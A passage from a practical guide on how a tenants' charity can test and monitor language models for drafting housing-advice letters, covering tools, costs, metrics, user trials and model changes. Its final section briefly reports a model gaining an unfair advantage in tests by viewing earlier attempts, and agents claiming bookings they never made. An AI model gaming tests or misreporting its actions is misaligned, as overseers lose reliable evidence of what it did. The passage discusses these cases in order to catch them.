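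For 240 drafts, the program replaces about two days of pasting, but a volunteer might need a day to learn it, so it saves little time on a single comparison. If the charity changes its prompt or a new model comes out, the program can produce a fresh set of drafts in minutes, while pasting takes another two days. Anyone who pastes by hand should use the supplier's developer interface, not its public chat site.

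The tools differ mainly in the skill they need and in who receives the tenants' messages.

| Kind of tool | Skill needed | Who receives the messages | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Ordinary office skills | The candidates' suppliers | One comparison of about 100 cases |
| Command-line program | Typing commands and editing a settings file | The suppliers of the candidates and of any model judge | Repeated comparisons |
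| Programming framework | Writing Python | The same suppliers | Systems that use tools or take many steps |
| Hosted tracing platform | A programmer to connect it, then a web page | The same suppliers and the platform | Finding faults in a live service |
| Model vendor's evaluation tools | From filling in a template to writing code | That vendor | Improving a prompt for the vendor's own models |

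Promptfoo is a widely used command-line program. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and DeepEval, from the company Confident AI, are open-source frameworks for people who write Python. Both can do much more than a charity needs to test letters.

A tracing platform records each step a system takes, such as which guide it attached and what the model received. Langfuse, which makes one, says in its guide for teams switching from Promptfoo that Promptfoo is a reasonable choice for anyone content to define tests in a settings file and get results in files. Switching later is fairly easy because each test case becomes one item in Langfuse, although simple text checks have to be rewritten as code. Splunk offers a similar platform that lets users set up test data on a web page and have a language model generate more, though these generated cases have the same weaknesses as any others.

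Model vendors' own tools vary widely. Google Cloud's *Evaluation batch upload* describes a spreadsheet template in which one row names the test and each later row holds one turn of a conversation, which is convenient for testing a chatbot that asks follow-up questions. OpenAI documents a model judge that a programmer can set up to return a numerical score. If the judge returns words instead, the software records a zero, so a formatting fault looks the same as a terrible answer. With any tool, someone should read a few of the lowest-scoring answers before trusting the scores.

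### One test case in Promptfoo

Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains how to list prompts, models and test cases in one settings file. The prompt contains placeholders, which the program fills from each test case. One of the charity's cases, with an invented message, might look like this:

```yaml
tests:
  - description: Eviction notice, bailiffs in last line
    vars:
      guide: file://eviction-guide.txt
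      referral_list: file://referral-list.txt
      message: "The notice is dated 3 March. How long have I got
        to answer? The boiler is broken so can I stop paying rent?
        Also bailiffs are coming Thursday"
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: 17 March
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: The first paragraph says that the law centre
          must see the case today.
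      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Does not suggest withholding rent, and warns that
          arrears give the landlord grounds for a claim.
```

The lines under "vars" are the model's input, and those under "assert" are the checks. The first check is a plain text search that ignores capitalisation, so a volunteer should read every draft that fails it. The other two use a model as the judge. Promptfoo's *LLM as a judge* has a similar example about cancelling a subscription, in which the judge returns a pass or fail with a reason.

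This case names the guide, so it doesn't test whether the charity's system would pick the right one. To test that, a programmer has to connect the program to the charity's own system instead of directly to the models.

People who dislike settings files can enter the prompts, models and cases on a page in their browser, though they still have to type a command to open it. They can also keep the cases in a spreadsheet, one per row, with the checks in a column called "__expected". Promptfoo's *Test cases* explains that commas separate the terms when a check in the spreadsheet lists several search terms, so a figure containing a comma needs quotation marks. Without them, the program reads a rent of £1,200 as "£1" and "200".

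The checks are optional. The charity could use the program only to collect the 240 drafts and export them as a spreadsheet, then remove the models' names, shuffle the rows and give them to volunteers to score. This is probably the best use of the program for a first comparison, since 240 drafts are few enough to score by hand.

Two default settings can spoil a comparison. If the user doesn't name a judge, the program picks one based on which companies' login details it finds, according to Promptfoo. A charity with an account only at candidate A's maker could end up with a judge from that same company. The program also reuses stored answers to save money. If a user runs a case five times to check a model's consistency without turning this off, the five answers will be identical.

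### Ownership and privacy

Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, which sells its own models and announced the purchase in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The program remains free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone inspect, copy and change the code. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep maintaining the free version and supporting other companies' models. The documentation covers recent models and still shows how to run Google's.

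None of this suggests that the program favours OpenAI, and because the code is public, a crude bias in the scoring would be easy to discover. The new owner is more likely to influence which features get attention. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and its announcement focused on security and compliance. A tenants' charity has more need of a simple way to compare letters. The charity can protect itself by naming its own judge, checking some scores by hand and keeping the master copy of its test cases in a spreadsheet that other tools can read.

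Promptfoo's claim that "your prompts never leave your machine" is true only if the models run on that machine too. With rented models, each message goes to the candidate's supplier, and using a model as a judge sends it to another company as well. The charity should therefore apply the same privacy conditions to the judge's supplier as to the candidates' suppliers.

Promptfoo's *Google Sheets Integration* describes a riskier shortcut, in which the program reads test cases from an online spreadsheet without logging in. This works only if anyone with the link can open the sheet, so it is unsuitable for tenants' messages, even with the names removed. According to earlier Promptfoo documentation, the program also collects basic anonymous usage data by default.

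### The cost of a full run

Suppliers charge per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The cost of one draft is

cost = (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price) ÷ 1,000,000

Candidate A's invented price of 6p a draft could consist of 1.2p for reading 6,000 tokens at £2 per million and 4.8p for writing 2,000 tokens at £24 per million. A 350-word letter is under 500 tokens, so most of the 2,000 would be the model's reasoning before it answers. Lowering the effort setting reduces that reasoning, which can cut the bill a lot.

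At the charity's invented prices, the main test would cost as follows.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from A at 6p | 80 | £4.80 |
| Drafts from B at half a penny | 80 | £0.40 |
| Drafts from C at 1p | 80 | £0.80 |
| Four more runs of the 12 same-day cases, all candidates | 144 | £3.60 |
| Optional model judge, two criteria per draft in the main run, at 1p | 480 | £4.80 |
| Total | | £14.40 |

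Real prices vary so much that the total could be far from this. On the index of business tasks mentioned earlier, eighty tasks would cost about $278 with Claude Fable 5 and $2.40 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A business task is probably much more work than a letter, so $278 is a pessimistic estimate for a test like the charity's.

If volunteers spend three minutes on each of the 240 drafts, they need 12 hours. At the £12 an hour used earlier, that time is worth £144, ten times the total bill for models.

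A mistake in the settings can still be expensive. Promptfoo can mark an answer as costing too much, but only after the answer has arrived, so this doesn't limit spending. It is safer to set a spending limit with each supplier and try five cases before running all eighty.

### Ready-made metrics

Most evaluation tools come with ready-made measures such as "faithfulness", "relevance" and "summary quality". These save work, but a buyer can't tell from their names what the software counts.

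AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which covers 17 organisations that had their AI systems tested, warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports what the model wrote or only that the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose a model uses a guide to draft ten claims about a tenant's position. The guide supports seven, doesn't mention two and contradicts one. The draft's faithfulness is 70% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

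Neither number shows which claim was wrong. If the wrong claim was the deadline, the draft is dangerous even at 90%. The same report describes this problem in a hospital that used a model to summarise medical reports. A standard measure of completeness may give every fact equal weight, even though a summary of a colonoscopy report could be worthless if it leaves out the number of polyps.

Measures of consistency can mislead in a similar way. Standard Chartered, a bank, tested a system that drafts emails to wealthy clients. It gave the system the same input repeatedly and calculated how similar the drafts were. This would detect drafts that went off topic. But two letters that differ only in that one says "14 days" and the other "21 days" are almost identical as text, so a charity that relied on such a score could miss the inconsistency it most needs to find.

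The more useful measures in the report were specific to the job. Tookitaki, which makes software for detecting money laundering, checked whether the right amounts, dates and names appeared in each account its assistant wrote. Changi Airport counted the questions its chatbot refused but should have answered. The charity's deadline criterion resembles Tookitaki's check, and its count of unnecessary referrals resembles Changi Airport's count.

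A test of a legal research assistant supports combining several measures. Resaro, the company that tested the assistant for the Singapore Academy of Law, concluded in *Grounding Legal Research* that it had to check whether the sources supported the answers, whether the citations were valid and whether anything was missing, as well as whether the answers were correct. Resaro also found that general-purpose test data was inadequate, since newer court decisions can replace older ones and a small change in a question can change the right answer. Resaro sells specialised testing and published no scores with these conclusions, but they agree with the Australian tenancy study by Liang and colleagues.

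Before using any ready-made measure, the charity can try it on ten drafts that volunteers have already scored, including some with dangerous errors. If the dangerous drafts don't score clearly worse than the rest, the measure is no use for choosing a model.

### Tests shared within a sector

Organisations that do similar work can share the cost of a test. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* is one example. Another is Legalbenchmarks.ai, a volunteer project in which more than 500 legal and AI professionals have taken part, according to HumanSignal, a company that sells data-labelling software. The project's second study compared models with people at drafting contracts. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project set up Weval so that people outside AI companies could write and publish tests on subjects they know.

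Published results soon go out of date. The Australian law firm Allens tested models on questions of Australian law in 2025, and noted that several developers had released newer models since the tests finished. The questions stay useful for longer than the scores, so if a sector body shares its questions and reference answers as well as its rankings, members can test newer models themselves.

If ten tenants' charities each contributed 20 enquiries to a shared test set (another invented example), they would have 200 cases instead of 80. They could then detect a gap of about 8 percentage points between two models, rather than 13, if the models' verdicts differed on 18% of the cases. One solicitor could write all the reference answers. The charities would need to work under the same housing law, because a deadline that is correct in England may be wrong in Scotland. They should also keep the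 set off public websites so that models are not trained on it.

Members would still need to test models on some enquiries of their own. A shared set can show which models handle housing law well, but each charity has its own guides and prompt. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong public scores may fail once it is part of a larger system.

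### Singapore's assurance pilot

The best account of what paid testers do comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. In February 2025, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Seventeen organisations, including banks, a hospital and an airport, took part, along with 16 testing firms. Sixteen of the 17 systems tested were already in use, some by a limited group.

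Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers then designed the tests. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common concern. Testers seldom used public benchmarks, except for general risks such as offensive content. They relied mostly on invented edge cases and on data specific to the job. Model judges and human reviewers each took part in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests. (The report's text and its table give the two figures the other way round.)

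Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17. Even a hospital with years of records needed someone to annotate them before the testers could use them. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took the two teams 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm SoftServe checked the steps inside the system as well as the final summary. The system extracts facts from a patient's reports and then recommends follow-up under a medical guideline. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version, then used a short program to apply the guideline to those facts. If the final recommendation was wrong, the team could tell which step had failed. The charity could do the same by separately checking the guide its system attached, the date the model took from the message and the deadline it calculated.

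The pilot cannot show whether outside testing is worth the money, because the organisers chose not to see the results. Nobody outside each pair knows how many faults the testers found, or whether the deployers would have found them anyway. Most participants were also far larger than a tenants' charity.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 systems from 14 sectors by May 2026. The most recent 13 included Resaro's test of the legal research assistant.

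A small foreign charity would probably gain little by applying to the sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires a system to add something new to what the organisers already know. The organisers introduce participants to testers for free, but the testers may charge a fee. The organisers were working on partial funding, with testing in Singapore as one of the conditions. Participants receive no certificate. IMDA's free *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* is more useful to outsiders because it covers how much testing a system needs and how to decide what score is good enough.

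### Hiring a tester

At an illustrative rate of £80 an hour, a tester who worked 40 of the hours in a typical pilot test would cost £3,200. The charity should spend that money on a solicitor instead, because it would pay for many hours of the solicitor's time and volunteers already check every draft before it goes out. A paid tester makes more sense for a service that replies to tenants without a human check, or for a group of charities that can split the fee.

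Until recently, buyers had no way to judge these firms. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testers in May 2026, and AI Verify Foundation's *News* reports that the first firms have since received accreditation. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's competence to test for a stated set of risks. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* makes clear that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes to the system.

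*CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) describes a similar scheme for companies that test the security of AI systems. The scheme can help a buyer find someone to check whether outsiders could extract tenants' data, but a good security tester may know nothing about eviction notices. Two competent firms may also test the same system differently. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results easier to reproduce and compare (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*).

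The charity should put these questions to a tester before signing anything:

1. What exactly will you test? The answer should name the model version, prompt, guides and settings, and not just the model.
2. Who decides what a right answer is? For housing law, this should be a named solicitor or a document that one has reviewed.
3. How does each measure work? The tester should be able to show a draft that passes and one that fails.
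4. How often does your model judge miss a bad draft? The tester should have measured this against human verdicts on the charity's own drafts.
5. How many cases will test each dangerous error, and what could a clean result rule out?
6. Do you earn money from any company whose model you are comparing? Arena, for example, sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.
7. Who will see the tenants' messages, and when will you delete them?
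8. What can we keep? The charity needs the cases, drafts and verdicts in an ordinary spreadsheet. Ten testers in the pilot used their own private software, which a client may be unable to run again.

The fifth question is worth pressing because even specialists can get the arithmetic wrong. In an article within the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 prompts would reveal such a failure only about 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

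A charity that can afford only a few hours of a tester's time should use them before the main test, when a badly worded criterion or a missing group of cases is still easy to fix. The tester can review the plan and the first 20 scored drafts.

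## Trials with real users and repeat tests after launch

Suppose the charity has chosen candidate C because its drafts did well on the held-back cases. The people who scored those drafts were looking for errors and had time to find them. In real use, a tenant may leave out an important fact, a busy volunteer may trust a wrong deadline, and a correct letter may still confuse its reader. The charity therefore needs to try C with real users before relying on it, and to repeat the tests after launch because the model, the guides and the enquiries will all change.

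### Models alone and people using them

The best measurement of how far performance can drop when ordinary people use a model comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios in which they had fallen ill at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

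The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
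| Control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

For GPT-4o, accuracy fell in two steps of similar size. The model named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Of the 30 conversations the team read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants then left out many of the right suggestions, and barely a third named a relevant condition in their final answer. Across all three models, 34% of the conditions suggested were right, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed, so people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

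Leaving out one detail could lead to dangerous advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 94.9% to about a third in naming the illness overstates the practical loss, because a patient needs to know where to go for care more than what the illness is called. On where to go, the models alone scored about 12 points higher than people using them. That gap still left people with a model no better off than people with a search engine.

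Tests without real users did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

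OpenAI replied that its current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, noted that people might behave differently when they are ill themselves. Both points are fair, since the participants took part in 2024 and were given invented illnesses. But a better model helps only if it asks for the facts people leave out. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and hospital doctors questioned the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, even though the doctors took 40% fewer turns.

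People and models can also do better together than apart. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. People probably leave out less when the question is already written than when they have to describe an illness. This result seems unusual, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

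The charity's volunteers are more like doctors checking a model's advice than like these patients. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians resisted 92% of the model's wrong answers when there was no supporting citation, but only 35% when there was one. They judged for themselves whether a source supported an answer, so some may have seen support because they already believed the answer. The charity should still be wary, because a wrong deadline will look trustworthy if it cites the charity's own eviction guide.

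### Three stages of a trial

The charity can increase the model's role gradually and decide in advance what would halt each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What to record | What halts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent drafts, four weeks | A volunteer writes the reply as usual, then reads C's draft. Only the volunteer's reply goes out. | Every difference over a deadline, a same-day referral or rent, and which version was right | A draft misses a same-day case or suggests withholding rent |
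| Edited drafts, four weeks | Five volunteers edit C's drafts, and a second person checks each letter before it goes out | The draft, the edited letter, the minutes spent and any errors the volunteer missed | Volunteers miss more dangerous errors than they made when writing alone |
| Limited release, three months | All volunteers use C, but only for deposit enquiries. Someone checks 20 random letters a month. | The same, plus complaints and what tenants understood | A dangerous error reaches a tenant, or editing takes longer than writing |

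After halting a stage, the charity looks for the cause. If its own system attached the wrong guide, the charity can correct that step and restart the stage. If the model keeps making the error after the prompt is changed, the charity should reject the model.

In the first stage, the volunteer writes a reply before reading the draft, because seeing the draft first would influence the reply. This stage also shows how often volunteers make mistakes on their own, which the main test could not. Reading 400 drafts at two minutes each takes about 13 hours.

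During the second stage, the charity can measure over-trust by planting errors. It takes 20 enquiries it has already answered, puts a wrong deadline in each draft reply and mixes them with the live ones. Volunteers should know that some drafts are tests, but not which. Suppose they correct 15 of the 20 (all these figures are invented). If C gets the deadline wrong in 3% of drafts, or 12 a month, about three of those errors would reach tenants. With only 20 planted errors, the true figure could be from one to six. If volunteers writing alone gave eight wrong deadlines a month, the drafts would probably still be an improvement.

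The third stage should also test whether tenants understand the letters. A volunteer can phone ten tenants and ask what they plan to do next and by when. If a tenant names the wrong date even though the letter gave the right one, the letter is unclear in a way that checking the draft would not have shown.

A chatbot that tenants use directly needs a stricter test before release, because no volunteer is there to catch mistakes. The charity could ask 30 people to act out a housing problem in their own words, with half using the chatbot and half using the charity's published guides. It would then score what each person decided to do, as Bean and colleagues did. Thirty people are too few to show a small benefit, but enough to reveal a common problem, such as most users never mentioning the date on their notice.

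### What edits, ratings and complaints miss

Once the service is running, the charity can track the edit rate (the share of drafts that volunteers change) without further testing. This rate measures how much work the drafts create, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because it falls both when drafts improve and when volunteers stop reading them carefully. The size of an edit also doesn't show its importance, so the charity should count changes to deadlines, referrals and rent advice separately from changes of wording.

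A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the answer may not have helped them. In the medical study, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they did not make better decisions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide based on the company's own practice and its customers', adds that user feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and rarely explains what went wrong. User feedback is still valuable because it reveals problems that nobody anticipated.

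Complaints are even rarer. A tenant who misses a deadline may never learn that the letter was wrong, or may find out only months later in court. If four wrong deadlines a month reached tenants and one tenant in ten complained (invented figures), the charity would receive a complaint roughly once every ten weeks. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the letters are safe. Even one complaint about a deadline justifies checking all the recent letters on that subject.

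### A small randomised comparison

A randomised comparison can show whether the drafts actually save time. For each enquiry, a coin toss decides whether the volunteer starts from C's draft or from a blank page. Every volunteer then works both ways, so a fast typist doesn't favour either method. Emergencies should stay outside the experiment. The smallest difference the charity can reliably detect, with the usual 80% power, is about

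difference = 2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

where s is the standard deviation of the time per letter and n is the number of letters in each group. If s is six minutes, 200 letters in each group can detect a difference of about 1.7 minutes, and the charity receives that many enquiries in a month.

The same experiment would be impractical for measuring rare errors. Detecting a fall in wrong deadlines from 3% to 1% would take about 770 letters in each group, or nearly four months of enquiries, and someone would have to check every letter. A service with ten enquiries a month can't run even the timing experiment in a reasonable time, so it should rely on careful reading and planted errors.

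*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial whose design is worth copying on a smaller scale. The researchers randomly assigned hospital patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or not use it, and measured outcomes such as the length of the consultation. They froze the chatbot before enrolling anyone. If a charity revised its prompt halfway through a trial, it would be averaging the results of two different systems.

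### Models that change or disappear

An organisation that rents a model cannot keep it unchanged for long. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, only eight weeks after releasing the older model for general use. Some model names, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind that name on 7 October, and recommends its GPT-6 models for live services. Choosing a fixed version avoids these planned updates, but the provider may still replace the model, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

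The companies' records show when models changed, not how the answers changed, so the charity has to measure the effect on its own drafts.

Providers also withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, after which requests to them fail. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models and three for specialised ones, but may give only two weeks for previews.

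| Model | Provider's shutdown date | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring most models, but it gave about half that for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a developer complained about this on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no such reason in its list of retirements. ChatGPT users get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

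Retirement dates also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave 23 August as the date there. Under its *Model Support Policy*, the hosting company DigitalOcean first warns customers 14 days before it retires a model. Candidate C's host might give equally short notice, but the charity could move C to another host because it is an open-weight model.

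Providers can also remove settings and tools. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its developer interface dated 21 October 2026, so a model judge fixed at temperature 0 may stop working after an upgrade. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November and directed users to Promptfoo. A charity that kept its test cases only in the dashboard would have to move them.

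### A routine for repeat tests

The 80 held-back cases can become the charity's fixed core set, provided nobody uses them to adjust prompts. The charity should run C on them once more at launch and treat that result as the baseline, because the winning score in the original comparison was probably a little lucky. After that, it can follow this routine:

1. Every week, run ten core cases and have a simple program compare the deadlines with the reference answers. At C's invented price, this costs 10p.
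2. Every quarter, run all 80 core cases and 40 fresh ones, drawn at random from that quarter's enquiries. This costs £1.20 and takes volunteers about six hours to score.
3. Run the core set again whenever the provider announces a change, or the charity changes its prompt, guides or document search.

Anthropic recommends a slightly different core of tasks the system already handles, with a pass rate near 100%, which makes a drop easy to notice. But this set is unfair to a replacement model because it leaves out the cases the old model failed, where the new one can improve. Keeping all 80 cases, including the failures, allows a fair comparison.

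The charity also needs a rule for deciding when results have got worse. It can count the core cases that passed before and fail now, and those that failed before and pass now. If nothing had changed, 5 new failures to 0 new passes would arise by chance less than one time in 20, as would 7 to 1, 9 to 2 or 10 to 3. Any of these results is a reason to delay a switch or investigate the live service. The rule will miss a decline of a few points, as the section on sample sizes explains. A stricter rule applies to dangerous errors. After a single new failure on a same-day case, the charity runs that case five more times and has a person read the results.

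Fresh cases reveal changes that a fixed set can't. If the core score holds but the fresh score falls, tenants are probably asking different questions, perhaps because of a new law. If both fall, the model or another part of the configuration has probably changed. A score from forty cases has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the charity should combine results from several quarters before concluding that a slow decline is real. When a guide changes, someone has to update the reference answers and score the current model again, or the old and new results will measure different things.

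With sixty days' notice, the charity can test replacements on the core set and then run four weeks of unsent drafts, but fourteen days leaves time only for the core set. Testing the runner-up, candidate B, on the same 80 cases each quarter would give the charity a tested fallback. This would cost 40p and take some time to score.

### When the model acts through tools

If the charity lets C book law-centre appointments and update tenants' records, C's actions could do harm that nobody would notice by reading its text. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript (the complete record of messages and tool use) from the outcome (the state of the system afterwards). For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

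When a tenant expects bailiffs on Thursday, the charity's test should therefore check that the appointments calendar has exactly one new booking, for the right tenant and before Thursday, and that no other records have changed. Some cases, such as a tenant asking how appointments work, should require no action, so that the test also catches unnecessary bookings.

The guide advises judging the result more than the steps taken to reach it, because agents often find valid methods that the tester didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it used a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. But a charity still needs to check the steps, because if C opens another tenant's file while making a correct booking, that is a privacy breach. The log should record every tool the model used, what it sent and what came back, so that someone can find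 such breaches and see where a failed task went wrong.

The charity should run tests in a copy of its system, with invented tenants, separate passwords and outgoing email switched off. It must reset the copy to its original state before each attempt, because an appointment left over from one run could make the next appear to succeed. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of earlier attempts.

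Before testing the model, a member of staff should complete each task by hand in the copy and confirm that the checks pass. Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark of research tasks rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. Repeated runs matter more when the model takes actions than when it writes drafts, because no volunteer corrects an action before it takes effect.

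The trial stages also apply here, with proposed actions in place of drafts. At first, the model only proposes a booking and a volunteer approves it. Later, the charity can let the model make bookings without approval, because staff can cancel a mistaken one. A volunteer should keep approving emails to landlords, because they can't be taken back.
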